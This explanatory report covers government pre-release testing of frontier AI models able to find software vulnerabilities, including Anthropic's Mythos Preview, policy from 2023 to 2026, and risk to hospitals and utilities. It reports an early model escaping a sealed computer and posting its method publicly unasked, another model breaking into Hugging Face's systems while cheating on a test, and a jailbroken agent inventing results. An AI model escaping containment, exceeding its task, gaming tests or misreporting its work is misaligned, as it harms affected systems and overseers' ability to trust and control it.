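# Government testing of frontier AI models before release, when the models can find thousands of software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure

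## What pre-deployment testing is and how hacking ability made it urgent

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find serious flaws in software used worldwide, and no government had a standing procedure for testing such a model before its release. In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

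Anthropic made the decision alone. It had briefed senior US officials beforehand, the Miami Herald reported, but it did not need government approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal rules for judging the risks of its models. Another American developer with the same model could have put it on sale that week without showing it to any agency.

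Pre-deployment testing checks a model's abilities and safeguards before anyone outside the developer and the testers can use it. British and American government bodies were already doing some of this by agreement with companies. Testing for hacking ability had low stakes at first, because two years before Mythos Preview the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on weakly defended test networks by itself.

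### The vocabulary, in one hospital

Nurses at a rural hospital might log in from home to a patient-records program that the hospital bought from a software company and that hundreds of other clinics also use. A mistake in the code makes the program skip the password check after one unusual series of requests. That mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone do what the software's owner did not allow. While the software company does not know about it, it is also a zero-day, and no fix exists. To steal patient files, someone has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working way to use it, such as a short program that makes the right requests and copies the files.

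Once the company learns of the mistake, it writes a patch, a corrected piece of code, but the hospital isn't protected until somebody there installs it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, the Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call this delay the patch gap. They write that a large share of real-world harm comes from flaws in that gap, and that the patch itself shows attackers where to look.

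The hospital is part of critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy, such as power, water, hospitals, banks and communications. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples.

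A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that this standard changes over time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today. Because these models are general-purpose, a developer can end up with a powerful hacking tool without setting out to build one. Anthropic, for example, attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its strength in coding and reasoning.

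The software company could ask such a model to find the mistake in the records program, but so could a thief. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that keep people from misusing a model's abilities. They can block the thief's request if the model runs on the developer's own computers. They give much less protection on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the thief can run a private copy that the developer can't monitor or recall.

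Testing before release matters so much for hacking because a public release gives everyone the ability on the same day, while patches reach hospitals one at a time. If testers learn what a model can do before release, the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or give the makers of hospital records software a few weeks to fix it before attackers get the model. If they learn it afterwards, the developer can restrict a hosted model only after attackers have had access to it, and can't restrict copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

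### Testing a model, auditing a company, watching users

Pre-deployment evaluation here means a government evaluating a model itself, with its own tests, before release. Developers also test their own models, often at length. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages, and most of the evaluations in it are the company's own. Anthropic also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations it does not name, and used their results in its risk assessment. But Anthropic picked the testers and decided what to do with their findings.

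Government testers can compare models from different companies in ways a developer cannot. In its system card's cyber benchmarks, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. The British testers had tested many companies' models since 2023, so they could also compare it with OpenAI's. The law firm Stephenson Harwood identifies this like-for-like comparison as the testers' advantage.

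An evaluation has to measure both the most a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To measure the first, testers need a version without the safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers often give American government testers such versions, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the US standards agency.

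An audit of procedures examines the company and may not include any testing of the model, so a company could pass one even if its model were very dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, reports that it held a 24-hour internal review before it let its staff widely use an early version of its model. An auditor would ask whether that review took place, who took part and whether they could have refused approval.

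Monitoring after release covers what real users do, which no test can fully predict. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built detectors for three categories of request: work that is almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; exploit development; and the search for vulnerabilities, which is usually legitimate. For vetted partners, the detectors flagged requests without blocking them, so that defenders could work. This monitoring catches misuse only after it has begun, and only on computers the developer controls.

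British testers lost pre-release access in September 2026. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let them test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users, and Anthropic sells the same model to everyone else, with tighter restrictions, as Fable 5.1. Ticong notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

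A government evaluation that starts shortly before a model's public launch can come after weeks of use by the developer and its partners. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. Anthropic concedes that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first used them internally. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

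### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American testing body. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department, and is the government's main contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested.

Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, AISI, which evaluates risks from advanced AI and had early access to Mythos Preview.

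The National Security Agency (NSA) is an American intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the June order, its director decides which models warrant government review. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government networks and infrastructure. Security teams at banks and power plants look to it for guidance on which threats to deal with first. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to Mythos two weeks after the model was announced, although the NSA was using it. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do. By then, the agency had lost more than a third of its staff.

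### American policy before April 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It asked developers to run safety evaluations and to report on models with possible military uses, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In August 2024, according to MeriTalk, the government's new AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) announced the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

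The agreements remained in place after President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A few weeks later Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its title. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

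The agreements were modest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes them as giving NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests, and they did not cover the other frontier companies.

The US government could have foreseen the change in hacking ability. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that the new models continued a trend that researchers had followed for years. In the summer of 2024, an AI agent found and fixed a flaw in a widely used database program during a government-run contest. In the late spring of 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days with the models then available, and by that summer Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20.

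Meserole's conclusion calls for some caution because he heads the Frontier Model Forum, which developers including Anthropic and OpenAI support, and he was arguing for strengthening existing channels rather than building new institutions. However, his examples are public and have specific dates, and the British testers, who sell no models, also describe Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving fast. A lack of warning is therefore unlikely to explain the missing procedure.

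Anthropic's restraint could not stand in for a procedure for long either. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities.

### The five parts of a formal mechanism

A formal mechanism is a standing procedure that settles five things before any particular model appears. Voluntary testing can be formal in this sense if everyone involved knows the terms in advance. In April 2026, the United States had settled none of the five for a model like Mythos Preview.

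- Which models. A developer needs a threshold that tells it whether its next model requires testing. None existed, and Anthropic itself judged that Mythos Preview was a special case.
- Which testers. CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability by mid-April, according to a Politico report relayed in Reuters' *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). The NSA had the model, CISA did not, and no rule explained the difference.
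- What access. Testers may get the finished product, or a version without safeguards, or inside information on how the developer built it. This depended on what each company agreed to hand over.
- How long. No review window existed, that is, no set period before release in which the government could test.
- What consequence. A result can lead to a release, a delay, stronger safeguards or a smaller circle of users, and someone has to hold the power to choose.

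Within weeks, the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seem to have worried about misuse and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. They had no specific legal authority to block a deployment and no threshold for doing so, so Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

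The phrase "no formal mechanism" was accurate in April 2026, but a voluntary, unpublished mechanism has existed since August. It rests on June's Executive Order 14409, which lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, the organisations that receive a model before the public does. The order also bars reading these provisions as creating a mandatory licence.

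Fortune (2026) reported that companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, but the public does not know which models it includes, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The public order specifies which agencies take part and how long the government may have a model, but not what happens if the tests go badly. Nobody outside the process can check whether the framework covers that.

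### Main events, April to October 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to partner organisations.
- 14 April: Reuters relays the report that CAISI is testing the model.
- 21 April: Axios reports that CISA has no access to it.
- About 1 May: news emerges that the White House has asked Anthropic not to widen access.
- 5 May: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
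- 21 May: President Trump calls off the signing of a broader draft order, as The Next Web reported.
- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: the Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's newer Mythos and Fable models, which ends public access to them.
- June: officials tell CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.
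- 26 June: the Commerce Department lets named US organisations use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.
- 26 June: OpenAI, at the government's request, releases GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.
- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
- 3 August: the White House says the voluntary framework is complete, but not what it contains, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).
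- 4 August: White House staff go over the framework with companies.
- 10 September: the framework is still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- 10 September: Ticong relays the report that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens three tiers of access to its most capable models for security professionals who qualify.
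- 13 October: Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists what remains unknown about the framework, including whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

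## What a count of thousands of vulnerabilities does and does not show

In April 2026, nobody had checked most of the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had found. The number came from the model's own reports, of which security contractors had reviewed 198. Later checks found that most of the reports they covered were correct, but a correct report does not show that an attacker could use the vulnerability to break into a hospital's systems.

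The word "vulnerability" in a headline can mean at least five things. The table lists each meaning, using the faulty patient-records program from the hospital example. Most of the totals come from the public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The severity figure comes from a progress report that Anthropic published on 22 May.

| Kind of flaw | In the hospital example | Public total |
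|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The model reports that the program may skip its password check | 37,966 by 2 November |
| Confirmed | A person reproduces the mistake | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed |
| Severe | The mistake exposes every patient's file, not just a help page | 1,094 of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked by May |
| With a working exploit | Someone builds a program that really copies the files | None |
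| Reachable in infrastructure | The hospital runs the faulty version, and an attacker can connect to it | None |

A flaw can be real and rated severe but still be unusable to an attacker, because another defence blocks the exploit or because a hospital has switched off the faulty feature. The dashboard has no column for whether a flaw has an exploit or whether an attacker can reach it, although those facts matter most to a hospital or a power company.

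### What Anthropic reported in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, describes how Anthropic's researchers ran their search. They gave the model a program and its source code on a sealed computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, and a final copy filtered out reports that seemed wrong or trivial. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings.

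They concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm these. All 112 flaws they reported in the Firefox browser using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were genuine. That accuracy may not carry over to a mistake like the hospital's skipped password check, which the tool can't detect because it doesn't cause a crash.

Two tests compared Mythos Preview with its predecessors. In one, the models tried to build exploits for Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. (Those are successful attempts on a shared set of flaws, so they do not add 181 vulnerabilities to any count.)

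The other test covered about 1,000 open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. The researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at the third, and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, roughly double, and a handful at the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs. It improved more in what it could do with a flaw than in how many crashes it caused.

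The flaws that Anthropic named varied widely in severity. The oldest, in OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, was not critical, and the researchers thought it would be hard to exploit. A flaw in the operating system FreeBSD was much worse, because it could give an outsider full control of a server. A flaw's age is good evidence that human reviewers and automatic tools had missed it, but does not show how much damage it could do.

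More than 99% of the findings had no patch at the time, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some of them, it published a hash of the report, which is a short code computed from the text. Any change to the text produces a completely different hash. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the company has not changed the text since publishing the hash, but this does not show that the flaw is real.

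The claim of thousands of severe flaws was therefore an extrapolation from the 198 reports that contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of these reports and came within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports held up equally well, they would contain more than a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands of additional high-severity ones.

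The sample of 198 reports is large enough for a rough estimate, although critics objected that it was small. If Anthropic had picked the reports at random, the margin of error on the 89% agreement rate would be only about four percentage points. But it sent the findings that looked most severe to human reviewers first, and agreement on those is weaker evidence about the thousands further down the list.

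### How the count shrinks

The May progress report allowed a better check. By then Anthropic had recorded 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094, or 62% of the 1,752, to be both real and severe.

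Applying that 62% to all 6,202 reports gives nearly 3,900 severe flaws, which was Anthropic's own projection. "Thousands" was therefore a reasonable estimate, even though reviewers rejected or downgraded more than a third of the model's severe ratings that they checked. The estimate assumed that the unchecked reports were as accurate as the checked ones.

Far fewer flaws had reached anyone who could fix them. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, reported that as of 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and 97 had been patched. Anthropic had sent most of the 1,596 without a human check because the projects' maintainers had asked to see them early. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports.

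By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of them and patched 629, about one in eight of those disclosed, up from one in sixteen in May. But the number of suspected flaws grew by about 90 a day, while Anthropic disclosed about 21 a day. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through its backlog at the pace of the first two months, and the backlog has grown since.

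The November figures need some care:

- Outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.
- Of the 5,087 disclosed flaws, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an independent check, and some of those may be false alarms.
- Three of the totals fell between October and November, because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports described the same flaws and stopped counting the repeats.
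- The 37,966 suspected flaws come from several Claude models, so the figure no longer measures Mythos Preview alone.

Severity is the hardest part to establish. On the November dashboard, the outside firms agreed exactly with the model's rating in 88% of cases, compared with 62% in May. However, the November figure covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out the ones the firms rejected. The May figure is a better guide to how often a reviewer will agree with the model's rating in a new report. Even in the November set, the firms upheld only 170 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings, although they lowered most of the others by just one level, to high.

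Separately, Anthropic says that after a month, about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. The partners assessed these flaws themselves, and outsiders cannot inspect the list.

Mozilla's result is more convincing because Mozilla fixed the 271 vulnerabilities it found in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Maintainers rarely change code unless they believe the flaw is real. Anthropic similarly says on its dashboard that the number of patches is a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed flaws, though a slow one.

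In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, including the slow work of patching, TNW (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027. Its usual limit has been 90 days. A shorter period should let outsiders check the count sooner, but it gives overloaded maintainers less time to fix the flaws.

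### The case against the count, and the reply

Some critics thought from the start that the announcement was mostly marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* contrasted the "thousands" with a test that yielded about 600 crashes and ten severe vulnerabilities, and said the test covered 7,000 pieces of open-source software. The test actually covered 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects. It was a benchmark with a single run per entry point, separate from the longer search that found the thousands.

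The article also wrongly reported that the model could not exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. Anthropic described how the model combined several of them to take complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. But the article was right that Anthropic could not yet confirm most of its findings.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's claims with public records. The main public catalogue gives each flaw an entry called a CVE record. In April, VulnCheck found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, 28 of them for flaws in Firefox. Only one record was explicitly tied to Project Glasswing.

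A low number was to be expected at that point. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so researchers normally wait for a fix or a deadline, and almost none of Anthropic's findings had a fix. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, still only about 0.5% of the year's total (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

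Garrity's complaint about Anthropic's record-keeping is better founded. Anthropic launched a public ledger of its findings in May, then did not update it for about three months. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that by late July more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own deadline for publication. After the update, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. In November the figures were 629 and 217. Part of the gap may exist because Anthropic reveals a finding's details in the ledger only when the finding's disclosure period ends, but an outsider cannot reconcile the two counts.

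Maintainers also rate the vulnerabilities as less severe than the model does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings both had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and the model doesn't see. That is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer the maintainers' ratings, since they know how people use the software.

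Of the five findings from Mythos in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. By VulnCheck's count, curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received this way. Because no person had reviewed the reports beforehand, curl's maintainers had to do the triage, sorting real and serious flaws from the rest.

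The security writer Bruce Schneier went further than Garrity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data they could not see. His objection was fair in May, but his denial is harder to reconcile with Mozilla's tenfold increase, though Mozilla was comparing Mythos with an older Anthropic model, not a competitor's.

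Independent data show a jump in recorded severe flaws this year. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 large organisations such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The highest monthly count before the April announcement was about 490. The count rose to around 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from more people looking. The data also don't show which flaws were found with Mythos Preview and which with other tools, but a fivefold rise across 21 organisations is hard to attribute to Anthropic's publicity.

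By the middle of 2026, attackers were known to have used 14 of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help, or 1.3%. One of the 14 came from Glasswing. Garrity notes that 1.3% is about the rate for all vulnerabilities. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far, but allows that this may change as stronger models spread.

The 1.3% is evidence against the idea that AI finds unusually dangerous flaws. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if attackers had the same models, because defenders found and reported many of these flaws and had a head start on fixing them, while attackers don't file CVE records for flaws they keep secret. Exploitation also takes time to show up. For flaws that attackers began using in the first half of 2026, the median delay after publication was 80 days.

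### Models that have caught up

Mythos Preview is no longer exceptional. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with it, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first public model of the same class, with added safeguards, according to Everpure's *Anthropic Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos and Fable 5*. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November and is even better at finding vulnerabilities. Microsoft has its own system for finding flaws, MDASH, which CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* groups with Glasswing.

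The clearest sign that this ability extends beyond finding flaws came from OpenAI in late July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a stronger unreleased model, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Epoch AI reports that the models chained at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. Three flaws would add very little to the count on Anthropic's dashboard, but the incident is stronger evidence of danger than several thousand unreviewed reports because the flaws were unknown, the models had working exploits for them, and the systems were live.

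### How much of this concerns infrastructure

Most of the published flaws are in general-purpose software that infrastructure operators use along with everyone else. Anthropic's list of public CVE records includes critical flaws in FreeRDP, which lets people control a computer remotely, and in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, which encrypt connections. Billions of devices use wolfSSL. The list also includes high-severity flaws in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems. Another high-severity flaw is in DHIS2, a system that health ministries in many countries use to manage health data.

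A bank or a water company probably runs some of this software. Whether it is exposed depends on which version it has, which features it uses and who can connect to the software. No published number measures that exposure.

There is much less public evidence for industrial control software, which runs equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. Only one product on the list of CVE records, open62541, is made specifically for industrial systems. It is a library that industrial machines use to exchange data. Its flaw has a high severity rating and two CVE records, but is one finding in Anthropic's ledger, so even a count of public records can overstate the number of flaws.

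Industrial suppliers at first had little chance to search for flaws with Anthropic's Mythos. The initial partners were mainly large technology and finance firms, and industrial suppliers complained about being excluded, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, including some in power, water and healthcare, and in October it enlisted 11 firms to help protect industrial systems. If no flaws in industrial products have been published, that may therefore mean only that few people had searched those products with these models.

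The most detailed public results come from Dragos, which sells security software for the networks that control power, water and gas. As a Glasswing partner, it searched its own products with Mythos Preview. In the largest search described in Dragos' *Refuted by Default*, the model produced 2,094 suspected flaws. Further copies of the model, instructed to disprove them, eliminated about 79%, leaving 440.

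Dragos then picked ten possible attacks, each combining several flaws, and tried them on running copies of its product. Five worked from start to finish, four worked in part and one failed. The model had rated eight of the ten critical, but only two were rated critical after the live tests and a final review.

The 79% isn't directly comparable with the 94% of findings that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed, because the two rates describe different points in the process. Dragos told its searching agents to report anything plausible and measured the result before any filtering, while the outside firms receive findings that Anthropic has already prioritised.

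Dragos also found that a count can be too low. One run with 748 agents confirmed no flaws because the test account lacked permission to reach the code under test. After Dragos corrected the setup, a second run confirmed 12 flaws, four of them critical. Dragos says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities it identified. These results cover software that monitors industrial networks, not the controllers that open a valve or trip a breaker.

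Industrial controllers may be harder to search for vulnerabilities. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* argues that finding flaws in them often takes the physical device and an understanding of the machinery it runs. Nozomi sells industrial security, so it has a reason to stress how specialized the field is, but an experiment by the security firm Forescout also suggests that controllers are difficult targets. Its researchers used Claude to adapt an existing exploit from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended up disabling the device (Kovacs, 2026, *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*). That result would be a failure for an attacker who wanted quiet control, but it would still cause an outage at a water company that relied on the controller.

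In August, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against exposed Siemens controllers in sectors that include energy, water and food, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026). An exposed controller may be in danger even if no model ever finds a new flaw in it, and a count of vulnerabilities would not include such a controller.

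## Why untested releases matter for critical infrastructure

Attackers can damage an exposed controller without a new flaw or a frontier model, so it takes a separate argument to show that an untested release endangers infrastructure. The usual one has five steps:

1. Power companies, water utilities, hospitals and banks run software that many others also use, and much of it is old.
2. They patch slowly, because they can't easily stop their systems and have few staff.
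3. The release of a capable model can help attackers find flaws faster than operators can patch them.
4. A developer that tests its own model does not pay for the damage at a hospital, and the hospital sees neither the model nor the results.
5. A government that tests the model early can warn operators and order repairs.

There is good evidence that operators run old, shared software and repair it slowly. The weakest part of the case for early testing is the claim that it would lead to repairs, because American agencies can warn a private hospital about a flaw but mostly can't make it install a patch.

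### Old software that many operators share

A flaw in a common component exposes every operator that runs it. Legacy computers and industrial control systems also often make electric and water utilities harder to secure, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

An operator may not know that it runs a faulty component, because a commercial product can contain many pieces of open-source code, each relying on others. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that infrastructure operators in particular lack information about how a given flaw could affect them. Some users run versions so old that the maker no longer supports them, and write their own patches.

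Shared software also helps defenders, since one patch can protect every user. CSIS adds that many small organisations are moving their data to cloud servers, where they can expect the same protection as large corporations. Moving to the cloud helps protect email and patient records, but it helps much less with a pump controller, and the connection to the cloud can itself be a weak point.

### How long repairs take

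Fixing a vulnerability takes time because the software's maker has to write a patch, the operator has to hear about it, and somebody has to install it.

Patches can already come too late. In March 2026 the security firm Mandiant said that exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That average excludes flaws that nobody exploits, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of the gap.

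VulnCheck found a less alarming median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first attacks. If patches came out with the flaws' details, operators that installed them within two months were protected before the first attacks for more than half of the flaws that attackers later used.

Two months is a demanding target for a hospital or a utility. Staff have to wait for a planned maintenance window to take equipment out of service, and they may need to test the patch first. While a hospital updates its records server, nurses work on paper. CSIS expects power plants and water utilities to lag because less-resourced sectors often lack money, urgency and technical expertise. Some industrial systems also need custom repairs, which cost more.

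The WannaCry ransomware, which spread around the world on 12 May 2017, is an example of the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying Windows flaw almost two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office later found that the attack had disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run its public hospitals. The health service's IT agency had sent the trusts critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch.

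CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 27 August 2026 to fix an Oracle flaw that attackers were exploiting and that could expose or alter critical data (Waqas, 2026, *CISA Warns Agencies to Patch Actively Exploited Oracle WebLogic Proxy Flaw*). The deadline did not bind rural utilities, which have fewer staff to install a patch.

But attackers hardly need new flaws if known ones stay unpatched for months. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. The AI-run campaigns that analysts have observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. On this view, a model that finds zero-days adds little to the danger.

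However, a capable model also makes known flaws easier to exploit. Meserole told the House subcommittee that small water, energy and health operators may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but that automation will probably change this. Testers should therefore measure how well a model can break into a poorly defended network using known flaws, as well as testing for zero-days.

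### Attackers and defenders use the same models

The best-known AI-run attack used a commercial product. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it disclosed that November and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and instructions) around Anthropic's coding agent. The operators told the agent it was doing defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding vulnerabilities to sorting stolen data, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

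Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The agent overstated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. The group's tools were mostly simple and open source, but the way the agent combined them and the number of targets it could attack were new.

The campaign is good evidence that attackers will use a released model and that a false cover story can get past its safeguards. It is weaker evidence about power and water systems, which were not among the reported targets. Anthropic could also watch what the attackers did because the model ran on Anthropic's own computers.

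Other attackers use AI agents too. Meserole lists groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, as well as criminals with little skill who have built and sold AI-generated ransomware.

No developer monitors how people use an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment published on 23 July and summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 took over a simulated corporate network by itself in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. On 41 recent flaws in a web browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times on average.

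Within four months of the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3, a weaker model still usable for hacking, was about to become available for anyone to download. An American review procedure could not have delayed it, because its developer is Chinese. The testers could only publish a warning, four days before the planned release of the weights.

Defenders gain from the same models, and this is the main argument for releasing them quickly. Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox show what a well-staffed team can do with them. Meserole points out that AI agents can also write patches, test them and sort through security alerts, which would especially help organisations with few staff. If operators could use a new model as effectively as attackers, its release might make infrastructure safer.

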